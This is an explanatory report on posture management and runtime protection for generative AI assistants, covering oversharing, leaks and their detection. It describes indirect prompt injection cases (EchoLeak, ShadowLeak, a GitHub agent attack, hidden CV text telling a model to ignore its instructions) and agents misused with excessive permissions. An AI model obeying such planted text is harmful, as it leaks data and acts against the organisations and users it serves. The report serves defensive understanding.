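# Data security posture management and runtime protection for generative AI applications

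## What are posture management and runtime protection, and what do they protect?

Generative AI applications are programs that send text to a language model and use its output. Examples include customer-service chatbots, assistants that answer questions from a company's own files, and agents, in which the model chooses actions and the program carries them out. To be useful at work, these programs need access to the organisation's data. The organisation then has to worry about what they will reveal and to whom, and what an outsider might trick them into doing.

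Before anyone queries the application, security teams use posture management to establish what sensitive data exists, where it is stored, and which people and programs can reach it. Once the application is in use, runtime protection inspects the text going to the model, the text coming back, and any action the model initiates, and can block, change or report them. Vendors of these products write most of the literature about them.

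### One request, from question to log

Suppose a company of 10,000 staff has an internal assistant that searches shared files and email. Staff send it 200,000 prompts a day, an average of 20 each, or about seven a second over an eight-hour day. The assistant works much like Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose data flow Microsoft documents step by step.

Suppose a sales manager types a two-line request asking where a customer's renewal stands and whether the application can send the customer a reply. Before calling the model, the application searches for relevant material and finds a contract, four emails from the customer and a spreadsheet. This retrieved material is the grounding data. The application combines it with the manager's request and its own standing instructions, which include answering from the documents, being polite and a list of tools the model may use. The combined text is the prompt.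 It may run to several pages, so a control that inspects only the manager's two lines will miss most of what the model receives.

The prompt goes to the model provider, which may be a different company from the one that built the application. The model returns text, called the output. Copilot processes the output again before the user reads it. Microsoft lists further searches of the company's data, "responsible AI" checks, reviews for security, compliance and privacy, and the generation of commands. In the example, the output contains a tool call, which is a request to run a function outside the model, here "send this email to this address". The model cannot send email itself, so the application sends it, using whatever credentials the application holds. Finally, Copilot stores each prompt and response in the user's chat history. A company that wants to investigate incidents will also want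 a log of the tool calls.

Which files an assistant can draw on depends on whose permissions its search uses. Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user could already open, but assistants that companies build themselves may not have this limit. *What is AI SPM?* (Stahi, 2025), a guide from the cloud-security vendor Upwind, describes a common design in which the application converts the question into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, looks up similar passages in a vector database (a store of documents in the same numeric form), and sends the matches to the model. Unless somebody builds per-user access control into that database, the manager can get answers from personnel files that the file server would block. The example company's assistant avoids this problem because it searches with the permissions of whoever is asking.

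### Which of the two could stop a given leak

Even so, the manager's request can go wrong in several places.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant an innocent question, and its search finds a spreadsheet listing the salaries of the whole sales department. Someone shared the folder with all staff three years ago and forgot about it, but nobody had found the file because nobody browses 10,000 people's folders. Security people call this oversharing, and posture management can prevent it. A scan finds the salary file and reports that everyone in the company can open it, and the owner then restricts access. Runtime protection would struggle to stop the exposure, because the manager has a valid account, the question is innocent and the permissions allow access to the file. A detector might recognise salaries in the output, but it would also have to know that this manager should not see them,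 and it can't rely on the permissions for that because they are wrong.

Now suppose the manager pastes the customer's bank details into the question. Posture management can fix little here, because the manager needs those details for the job and is allowed to open them. A runtime control can mask the account number before the prompt leaves the company, or block the prompt.

One of the four emails could also carry a hidden line telling the assistant to attach the spreadsheet to its reply and copy in an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that arrives in retrieved text rather than in what the user typed. Runtime protection can catch it when the email enters the prompt, when the output comes back, or when the application is about to send the message. Posture management cannot keep the email out, because the mailbox has to accept mail from strangers, but it can limit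 what the attacker could obtain. If the owner restricted access to the salary folder last month, the assistant cannot open the spreadsheet or attach it.

Finally, the log holds a copy of the question, the salaries and the bank details. A contractor who can read the company's log storage can get all of this without sending the assistant a request. A control that watches requests has nothing to inspect in this case, so only posture management helps.

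Where either approach could work, the posture fix seems more reliable, because a file that retrieval cannot reach stays out of all 200,000 prompts, while a detector has to judge each one correctly. But an organisation that relied on posture management alone would have no protection against the pasted bank details and only partial protection against the email. The analyst firm Gartner (2026) expects that through 2029 over half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access control and prompt injection, which are roughly a posture problem and a runtime problem respectively. Its announcement gives no method for the forecast.

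### The older tools underneath

Both approaches predate language models. Data loss prevention (DLP) applies rules that recognise sensitive content, such as a card number, and stop it from leaving through a given channel, such as email or a web upload. In *Data Loss Prevention*, Liu and Kuhn (2010) urged organisations to understand what sensitive data they hold, what controls apply to it and how to keep it from leaking. Products now package much of that advice under newer names. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, describe the typical use for generative AI, in which DLP can raise an alert, demand a justification or block the transfer when an employee pastes source code or client records into a personal chatbot account.

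A cloud access security broker sits on the network between an organisation's users and the cloud services they use. According to the US standards agency NIST, the first generation only discovered which services staff were using, approved or not, while the current generation also enforces policy on those services, including data loss prevention (DLP). Cloud security posture management (CSPM) checks the settings of rented infrastructure, such as whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. Later "posture" products developed directly from CSPM.

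The remaining tools collect and connect evidence. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from across a network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how a well-configured SIEM compares these logs with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules to pick out unusual events. XDR (extended detection and response) joins detections from devices, user identities and cloud services, so that an odd login and an odd download appear as one incident. It can also respond, for example by cutting a laptop off from the network. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that receives the alerts, investigates them and acts on them. In the example company, the team could not read 200,000 prompts a day, so software has to select what reaches them.

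### Why ordinary tools miss much of this traffic

Gartner observes that traditional security tools often treat AI applications like any other software. At the example company, the manager's prompt looks like an encrypted web request from a known employee to an approved supplier. NIST lists firewalls that can decrypt such traffic and check it for malware or attempts to smuggle data out, but the decrypted text is ordinary English. The hidden line in the customer's email is a sentence asking for an attachment, which is a common request in offices, and it contains no malicious code and exploits no bug in the mail program.

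Leaks can look just as ordinary. A DLP rule that matches the format of bank account numbers will catch a pasted account number, but it will miss a model's answer that one regional head earns about twice as much as another. The model has turned a column of figures into prose that still reveals confidential information but no longer contains a pattern the rule can match.

Stahi points out that a cloud posture (CSPM) scan will report a storage bucket and a server, but not that the bucket feeds an assistant's search index or that the server runs an agent able to change customer records. Each resource can have good settings while the combination is dangerous. A SIEM can analyse only the logs it receives. If nobody has connected the assistant's log to it, the SOC will see that the manager logged in at nine, but not what the assistant did afterwards.

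Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. No equivalent exists for a language model, which receives instructions, question and retrieved emails as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In his example, a recruiter's assistant scores CVs against a job description. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so.

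Developers can train models to give priority to the real instructions, and can label the untrusted parts of a prompt. David C thinks both are worth doing, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and other text that the underlying technology does not have, and he expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He thinks it is better compared to a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker talks a trusted program into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. He is especially wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword the request endlessly, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. His argument from how models process text is strong. If he is right, runtime protection makes a successful attack less likely but cannot prevent every one, so a company has to plan for the attempts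 that get through.

### Where the names come from

IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* credits Gartner with first identifying DSPM, in its 2022 Hype Cycle for Data Security, a yearly report on how technologies are maturing. Gartner's definition, as it appears in Security Today's *Concentric AI Included in Newly Created Data Security Posture Management Category* (2022), covers where sensitive data is, who has access to it, how people have used it, and how secure the data store or application is. Laminar, one of the vendors Gartner named as examples, reported that Gartner gave the new category its highest benefit rating, "transformational".

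But the phrase was already in use. Polar Security (2022), an Israeli startup, announced a "DSPM (Data Security Posture Management) platform" on 19 January, months before the Hype Cycle came out. VentureBeat covered the launch the same day and put the phrase in quotation marks. Polar may not have been the first to use it. The kind of product is older. Security Boulevard's *Symmetry Systems Launches, Ready to Redefine Data Store and Object Security* (2020) announced a tool for finding out what data a company holds across its data stores, under the label DSOS. That label did not catch on, and Gartner Peer Insights, the firm's site for customer reviews, now lists Symmetry among 51 DSPM products. So Gartner seems to have made the category official without coining its name. Its current definition, unlike the 2022 wording, also mentions risks from the use of AI.

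AI security posture management (AI-SPM) takes the same kind of inventory of AI systems: models, agents, their standing instructions, the databases they search and the tools they can call. Stahi distinguishes the products by what they check. CSPM checks whether a storage bucket has safe settings, and DSPM checks what data is in it and who can access that data. AI-SPM checks which model trains on the data or retrieves from it, and whether the model's answers could expose it. In the example company, DSPM would find the salary spreadsheet, while AI-SPM would find the assistant and record that it can search the spreadsheet's folder and send email to outsiders.

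Vendors disagree about where AI-SPM ends. Stahi says it is "not a runtime blocker" and leaves stopping live attacks to other tools. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)?* says it continuously monitors prompts for misuse and scans outputs for sensitive data, which most people would call runtime protection. Vendors probably draw the boundary to match their products. Upwind sells live detection under a separate name, AI-DR, while Palo Alto Networks sells one suite that covers development through runtime. The Palo Alto page even expands DSPM as "data security and privacy management" and counts DLP as part of it.

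Analysts have not settled the matter. In August 2026 Gartner divided spending on securing AI into four named areas, none of which has "posture" or "runtime" in its name:

| Area | Spending in 2026, millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 |
| AI usage control | 433 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 |
| AI gateways | 251 |
| Other | 1,368 |
| Total | 2,835 |

Nearly half the money is categorised as "other". The largest named area, AI application security, includes both approaches. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings* defines it as a combination of security testing, exposure management and runtime defence. The page lists 22 products and describes one of them, presumably by mistake, as software for automated cryptocurrency trading. In March 2026, Gartner (2026) was using another umbrella term, "AI security platforms", for products that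 cover both outside AI services and applications a company builds itself. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* reproduces another Gartner scheme, which has a layer called "AI runtime inspection and enforcement".

A product's category is therefore less useful to a buyer than knowing which step of the request the product acts on. The definitions below follow that distinction. DSPM means continuously discovering and classifying data and assessing who and what can reach it. AI-SPM means doing the same for models, agents and their configuration, and, as in Stahi's usage, it covers nothing further. Anything that inspects, blocks, changes or reports a live prompt, output or tool call is runtime protection, even if the vendor sells it as AI-SPM.

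## How do deployed generative AI applications leak data or get misused?

Employees can put confidential material into a generative AI application, and the application can show it to colleagues who should not see it. Outsiders can plant text that makes the application send them data or damage the systems it can access. They can also steal the access key to a model and run up charges on its owner's account. Some of these attacks have had real victims, while others have worked only in researchers' tests.

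### Staff paste secrets into a prompt

In spring 2023, Korean newspapers reported that employees in Samsung's semiconductor business had given ChatGPT confidential material three times within weeks of being allowed to use it. Some pasted in source code to get help with it, and one submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. The employees were using the tool for work it does well, and no attack was involved, but the text ended up on another company's servers, where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it. Samsung barred such tools from company devices that May.

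Entering sensitive data into a generative AI application discloses it to the provider, and the application can later disclose it to other users. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) describes the typical sequence: users accidentally enter personal details, financial data or credentials, and the system later reveals them in conversation. This can happen only if the text is kept after the request, for example in training data or in a search index that other users share. The second disclosure is therefore much less likely if the provider deletes prompts after answering and does not train on them, although a leak at the provider would still expose whatever it had kept.

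At the example company, which handles 200,000 prompts a day, one accidental disclosure per 10,000 prompts would mean 20 disclosures a day. The company would probably hear about very few of them, because employees who get a useful answer have no reason to report anything.

### Search finds files that people shared too widely

Leaks like the salary spreadsheet in the sales manager's search results have happened in practice. In November 2024 Business Insider reported complaints from Microsoft 365 Copilot customers and quoted a Microsoft employee who said ordinary staff could suddenly see the chief executive's emails. Copilot was following permissions that customers had set too loosely, often years earlier, and it made the mistake easy to exploit.

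Ordinary file search could have found the same documents, since it usually works from the same permissions. But the person searching had to guess a word in the file and then open it. An assistant matches a question to a passage by meaning and answers from it, so someone can learn a colleague's salary without knowing that the spreadsheet that lists it exists.

This kind of leak leaves little trace because the log shows only an ordinary question and answer. There is no software flaw to report, and an employee who learns what the regional heads earn may not tell anyone.

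### EchoLeak, an email that made Copilot send data out

On 11 June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that exploits a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot to see whether it had weaknesses like those that let attackers take control of people's devices in the 1990s. He compared EchoLeak to "zero click" attacks on mobile phones, which work without the victim doing anything.

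The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot's search adds the email to the prompt as grounding data. The model follows the planted instructions and collects information from elsewhere in the employee's files and messages. It writes that information into a web address on a server the attacker controls. Any request for that address sends the data to the server, and the attacker reads it from the server's log.

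Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that used web addresses in the same way against a dozen earlier products. In the basic form, the victim has to click a link in the model's answer, but EchoLeak required no clicks. The employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot searched the mailbox on its own. The employee did not have to follow a link either, because software that displays an answer can automatically fetch outside content, such as an image, and doing so sends a request to the attacker's server. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Aim described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

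UNU's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations among the material Copilot can draw on. Copilot searches with the signed-in user's permissions, so one email could expose at most what its recipient could open. In a company with many overshared folders, that could include other employees' salaries.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and notes that both records describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user interaction. The GCVE vulnerability database entry (2025) includes a separate assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the technical impact "total", considered the attack automatable and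 recorded no exploitation.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. According to The Decoder, it received Aim's warning in January 2025 and released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and Aim delayed its disclosure until Microsoft had dealt with them. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains that Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Customers also had no public warning during those months. Microsoft says nobody exploited the flaw. It was probably in the best position to know because it ran the service, but outsiders have little means of checking.

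Aim calls the underlying problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted outside text gets a model to use privileged internal data. Gruss considers it a design flaw in AI agents generally. Aim sells AI security, so it benefits from that view, but Willison had reached much the same conclusion from other products. He warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and some way of sending data out. The sales manager's assistant meets all three conditions, as would most assistants that can read a mailbox and send a reply.

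ShadowLeak, a related attack, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an email with visually hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated controlled test. The outbound request came from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring on employee laptops could have shown nothing.

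### Agents with more access than the task needs

In 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed how an AI agent with excess permissions can leak data during a harmless task. In their example, a developer uses an agent with GitHub, a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside tools and data. An attacker posts a bug report containing instructions for the agent in a public repository. When the agent reads the report, it follows the instructions and copies the contents of the developer's private repositories into a proposed code change that anybody can read.

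The agent needed only the public repository for this task. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, explains that the attack succeeded because a single access token opened every repository, including private ones with salary data and confidential projects. With a narrower token, the attacker could have fooled the model just as easily but would have obtained only code that was already public.

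Real attackers have tried similar things. In 2025, someone tampered with a code editor extension for Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, in an attempt to wipe every machine that had the extension installed. The planted command started the assistant in a mode that let it use all its tools without approval and did not wait for a person to respond. Red Canary says the attack failed only because the attacker seems to have left one word out of the command.

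The s1ngularity attack, another case in Red Canary's guide, began with malicious packages on npm, a public library of reusable code. Prompts inside the packages directed AI tools on developers' machines to search for cryptocurrency wallets and stored credentials. The attackers used the AI tools as capable search programs with access to the files, and did not need them to break in because they were already running code on those machines.

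The security community calls this problem excessive agency. Coker attributes it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The GitHub token had excessive permissions, and the Amazon Q command exploited a mode with too much autonomy. The example company's assistant has excessive functionality if its email tool accepts any address but staff only use it to answer existing customers.

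### Stolen keys that run models at the owner's expense

A company usually pays for a model by usage, and its applications identify themselves to the provider with an API key, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who has the key can send prompts at the company's expense. Red Canary warns that keys turn up in code repositories, log files and packaged software, and that an attacker can reuse a long-lived key indefinitely.

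Sysdig, a cloud-security vendor, described such a theft in May 2024 and called it "LLMjacking". The attackers broke into a server through an old flaw in a web framework, took its cloud credentials and used them to reach commercial language models. They also checked whether the account was logging prompts. Sysdig believed they meant to sell access, and estimated that the victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. That estimate assumes the attackers used the account's full allowance around the clock, so most victims would lose less.

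A stolen key may cause its owner worse problems than the bill for its use. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer keys to access its image-generating models and selling that access to others, who made harmful pictures. Investigators who traced such a picture would first reach the account of the company whose key was stolen.

Agents can make misuse more expensive, whether or not it involves a stolen key. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security vendor, that one request to an agent can trigger dozens or hundreds of operations, including further calls to the model and new cloud workloads. An agent stuck in a loop can use up a budget this way even without an attacker.

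### The OWASP ranking and its incident data

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose lists of common security risks many software teams use as checklists. In August 2026 it published the third version of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the order and the changes since the previous edition:

| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
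|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Planted or crafted text changes what the model does | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through the application | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its task requires | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, datasets or software packages come from an unsafe source | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
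| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs act on a false but credible output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract hidden instructions or tool descriptions | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The retrieval database leaks data or returns corrupted passages | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without checking it | 5 |

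Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, ReversingLabs reports, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote still determines three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents a quarter, because project leaders did not want one unusual year of data to override the vote.

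An incident here is not necessarily a breach, because vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has used them to do harm. EchoLeak, for example, has an entry but no known victim. The 6,639 records are therefore better evidence of where applications are weak than of how often companies lose data.

The rise of excessive agency seems well founded, because expert judgement and the incident record both support it. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the two agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti makes the same point, but elsewhere on its page gives sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. The way companies use models has also changed. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began,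 but that agents with memory and access to tools had become normal by 2026.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, disagrees with the ranking. He argues that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave the organisation less secure. That may be a fair point about an agent whose job is to fix software, but it doesn't justify giving a sales assistant access to personnel files.

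The ten risks depend on each other, and ranking them as separate kinds of attack hides this. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the OWASP document that places ways into a system in an outer ring, amplifiers in a middle ring and the resulting harm at the centre. Excessive agency and improper output handling are amplifiers. In EchoLeak, a prompt injection was the way in, an automatic fetch of the model's output was an amplifier and the disclosure of company data was the harm.

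### Does prompt injection deserve first place?

Going by the incident data alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. It holds first place because practitioners voted it there.

The people who ranked the dangers may be overrating prompt injection. It is the oldest and best-known weakness specific to language models, and they may have chosen the danger they had heard most about. Attackers also have easier options, such as using stolen keys, which work more reliably than injected instructions. Many people involved with the list also have something to sell. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, points out that Steve Wilson, who co-led the project, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and that the project's new sponsors include the vendors F5 and WitnessAI. Still, the project's main advice is to assume that the model will be fooled and to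 limit what it can reach, which does little to promote injection filters.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," its report says in a passage quoted by Coker. This is possible, but it is a convenient explanation because it lets OWASP treat injection as a serious risk whether the count is high or low. Testing it would require knowing how many attacks those defences stop, which the count of public incidents does not include. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If that is true, more attacks should be succeeding, even if they are missing from the public count.

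Prompt injection attacks may be going unseen. A ShadowLeak attack could bypass all the monitoring its victim had. Public vulnerability databases mostly cover products that many customers use, so an attack on an assistant that a bank built for its own staff would probably never appear in them. Even recorded attacks may be filed under another heading. The official title of the EchoLeak entry is "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and only the description mentions command injection, so a classifier could reasonably file it under information disclosure, the second risk on the list, rather than prompt injection, the first.

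Practitioners, by contrast, ranked misinformation near the bottom, though it was near the top in the incident data. Invicti takes this as a warning that teams underestimate wrong answers now that agents act on them. It gives the example of an assistant that invents a software flaw and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. But part of the gap may exist because users can more easily notice and complain about a false answer than a successful injection, which works best undetected.

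The low count is therefore weak evidence that prompt injection is rare, and no evidence that it is common. Willison's three conditions are a better guide to the risk in a particular application than the ranking is. A chatbot that answers from public product manuals and has no tools can leak very little, even if it is easy to fool. For an assistant that reads outside email, searches company files and can send messages, prompt injection should be at or near the top of the list of risks.

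### How many organisations report a breach

Surveys can capture incidents that never reach a public database, but only if somebody noticed them. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, funded by IBM and researched by the Ponemon Institute, covers 600 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% did not know whether they had had one. Among those that reported such a breach, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI.

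The 13% covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the share among all companies is probably lower. It amounts to about 78 organisations, too few to draw firm conclusions about any one industry or type of attack. The same report found that 20% had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without approval. On these figures, unapproved tools are at least as large a problem as attacks on the applications a company has chosen to deploy.

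In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, 32% said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt in the previous 12 months. This is higher than IBM's figure, but the two do not contradict each other, because Gartner counted attacks whether or not they succeeded and the samples differ. Gartner's result suggests that attackers are trying prompt injection far more often than the public incident record implies. Both IBM and Gartner sell products or advice to people concerned about these figures, and neither survey can count leaks that the victims never discovered.

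## How does posture management find and reduce exposed data?

A posture management product lists the places where an organisation keeps data, reads some or all of the files in them, identifies the sensitive ones and works out who can open them. It ranks the worst exposures, somebody fixes them, and the product scans again. If one step misses an exposed file, the later steps do not catch it.

Suppose the example company has 1,000,000 files. Of these, 20,000 are sensitive, including the salary spreadsheet that all 10,000 staff can open.

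### Listing the stores and choosing what to read

To build the inventory, the product logs in to each cloud service as an administrator and lists that service's sites, mailboxes, storage buckets and databases. This finds forgotten data stores, but only in accounts that someone has connected to the product.

Reading every file takes time and computing power, so many products read only a sample. Sampling works well for databases, because a few hundred rows are usually enough to show that a column holds card numbers. It works less well for folders. If 10 of a folder's 10,000 files are sensitive and the product reads 500 at random, it has about a 60% chance of missing all 10.

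By default, Microsoft's data security and compliance suite, Purview, runs a weekly assessment of the 100 most used sites in SharePoint, the service where Microsoft 365 customers keep shared files. Microsoft limits assessments to 200,000 items per location and warns that file counts may be inaccurate above 100,000. Starting with busy sites is sensible, but the default assessment will miss a salary file on a quiet site, even though Copilot's search will reach it. An administrator would have to set up a custom assessment that includes the site.

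### Recognising sensitive content

The simplest way to classify a file is to search it for a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. For card numbers, a checksum called the Luhn test removes many false matches. It doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is divisible by ten. About one random number in ten also passes, so a spreadsheet of 10,000 sixteen-digit order numbers would still yield around 1,000 false card numbers. Products therefore also look for nearby words such as "expiry".

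Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data, combines patterns with a language-processing model that recognises names. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on payments made by AI agents, reports that the pattern rules give a match a score of 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum. Developers chose these scores by judgement, so 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are real. Unlike the patterns, the model can find names it has never seen before, but *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) notes that it uses more processor time and takes seconds to load.

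Published results for this kind of detector are poor. Presidio did best of the systems tested on *PIIBench* (2026), a test set that merges several collections of personal data, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.14. It found none of the 23 card numbers, possibly because made-up card numbers in test data often fail the checksum. Detectors also had to mark the exact start and end of each item. A posture scan should do better because it only has to detect that a file contains a card number somewhere. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 62% precision and 63% recall for a small trained detector from OpenAI on 100 synthetic samples. Dates caused 44.5% of its false alarms, and the items it most often missed were non-English addresses.

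Exact data match compares files with the organisation's real records rather than guessing. The payroll department exports a table of names, employee numbers and salaries, and the product stores a one-way code, or hash, for each value. During a scan, it hashes the values in each file and looks for matches. A real employee number next to that employee's surname raises an alert, but a random six-digit number no longer does. This would probably catch the salary spreadsheet if the export is recent, but not a memo saying that someone earns "about 85k".

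Document fingerprinting works on whole texts. The product stores codes for the overlapping runs of words in a known document, such as the company's blank employment contract, and counts any file that shares enough of those codes as a copy. This works well for forms and templates but badly for rewritten text. Few public accuracy figures exist for exact data match and fingerprinting, probably because the results depend heavily on each organisation's own records.

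A trained classifier learns from examples what sensitive documents tend to look like. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested six classifiers on 16,000 US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, using the secrecy markings officials had given each cable. BERT, a small language model by current standards, found 86.7% of the sensitive cables, and 92.2% of the cables it flagged were sensitive. A statistical model that weighs individual words and needs much less computation found almost as many, 86.4%, but only 87.3% of the cables it flagged were sensitive.

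The same study shows how an accuracy figure can mislead. The cheaper model was 99% accurate on the raw cables, but many of them included their own classification, either as a code at the start of a paragraph or in a phrase such as "this cable is classified SECRET". When Zainab and colleagues removed these markings, accuracy fell to 86%. The classifier had mostly learned to spot the markings. Company files present the same problem, because a contract with "Confidential" in the footer is easier to classify than a salary spreadsheet with no marking. Buyers offered a product with 99% accuracy should ask how accurate it is on unmarked files.

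Language models can take more context into account than pattern matching can. A password in a training manual and one in a live configuration file match the same pattern, but only the second is a leak. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to classify documents as safe or as containing one of six kinds of dangerous content. The model correctly classified 95.0% of 1,000 test documents, while commercial models given only a prompt scored between 75.4% and 79.9%.

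That gap probably overstates the benefit of the extra training. The 1,000 documents were synthetic, as was more than half of the training data. All the models got the same prompt, which nobody had tuned for the commercial ones. The commercial models included GPT-5, which stronger models have since replaced. The open model scored 86.3% even before the extra training, which suggests that the prompt or the test suited it. The trained version still scored 93.8% on 500 documents from public datasets, so the method seems to work outside its own benchmark.

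Dobrovolskyi ran the model locally because sending every file to an outside provider to check whether it is confidential would create the exposure that the scan is supposed to prevent, as it would for any company. Speed is also a constraint, since a machine that needed five seconds per file would take 58 days to scan a million files. It makes more sense to use pattern matching on every file and the language model only for doubtful cases.

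### What 90% recall leaves behind

A classifier with 90% recall and 95% precision, which is better than most of the published results, would find 18,000 of the company's 20,000 sensitive files and miss 2,000. It would flag about 18,950 files, of which about 950 would not be sensitive.

The 950 false alarms are a nuisance, but someone can open and dismiss them. The 2,000 missed files are a bigger problem, because the report does not list them and they look the same as the 979,000 harmless files that the scan also did not flag. The company can estimate how many it has missed by having people read a random sample of unflagged files. Only about one unflagged file in 500 is sensitive, so a sample of 5,000 would turn up around ten. Few companies are likely to do that much reading for a rough estimate.

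Precision of 95% is also hard to achieve when so few files are sensitive. The classifier would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand of the 980,000 harmless files. BERT's results imply that it flagged about 8% of the harmless cables, but its precision was still 92% because more than half of the cables in the test were sensitive. At the example company, where 2% of files are sensitive, the same error rates would produce about 17,300 real finds and 79,000 false ones, a precision of 18%. Office files are probably easier to tell apart than diplomatic cables, since many are logos, templates and lunch menus. An administrator can also set a stricter threshold, though the classifier would then miss more sensitive files. Even so, precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in a real file store.

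### Who can open a file and who needs it

Once the product has a list of sensitive files, it calculates each file's effective permissions, meaning everyone who can open it by any route. It starts with the people named on the file and adds the members of every group named there, including groups inside other groups. It then adds anyone whose access is inherited from the file's folder or site, and anyone who can use a sharing link. The salary file inherits its folder's access, so all 10,000 staff can open it.

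Working out who needs the file is harder, because no system records need. A product can estimate it from job roles or from who has opened the file in the past few months. If payroll and the heads of sales total 12 people, 9,988 people have access they do not need. Usage logs can miss people who need the file and include people who do not. A director who opens the file once a year for the pay review will not appear in a 90-day log. An assistant that retrieved the file while answering a sales manager's question could leave a record that looks like legitimate use, so a product should count retrievals by assistants separately.

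The product then ranks the exposures, usually with a formula that its vendor keeps private. A simple version gives each file a sensitivity weight from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by the number of people with excess access:

| File | Can open | Need it | Excess | Weight | Weight × excess | Weight × log₁₀(excess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 10,000 | 12 | 9,988 | 4 | 39,952 | 16.0 |
| Old price list | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 1 | 9,700 | 4.0 |
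| Customers' bank details | 60 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 8.0 |

Simple multiplication ranks an old price list far above customers' bank details, because the number of people outweighs the other factors. Taking the logarithm of the excess, as in the last column, moves the bank details into second place. Both formulas rank the salary file first, so the choice between them mainly affects the thousands of exposures lower down, which a small team may never get to.

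### Fixing exposures and scanning again

For each site it assesses, Purview shows how many items are open to everyone in the organisation, to specific people, to outsiders, or to anyone with a link. It looks for Microsoft's built-in types of sensitive information and customer-defined types, as Ilango (2026), a Microsoft employee, confirmed in a forum reply.

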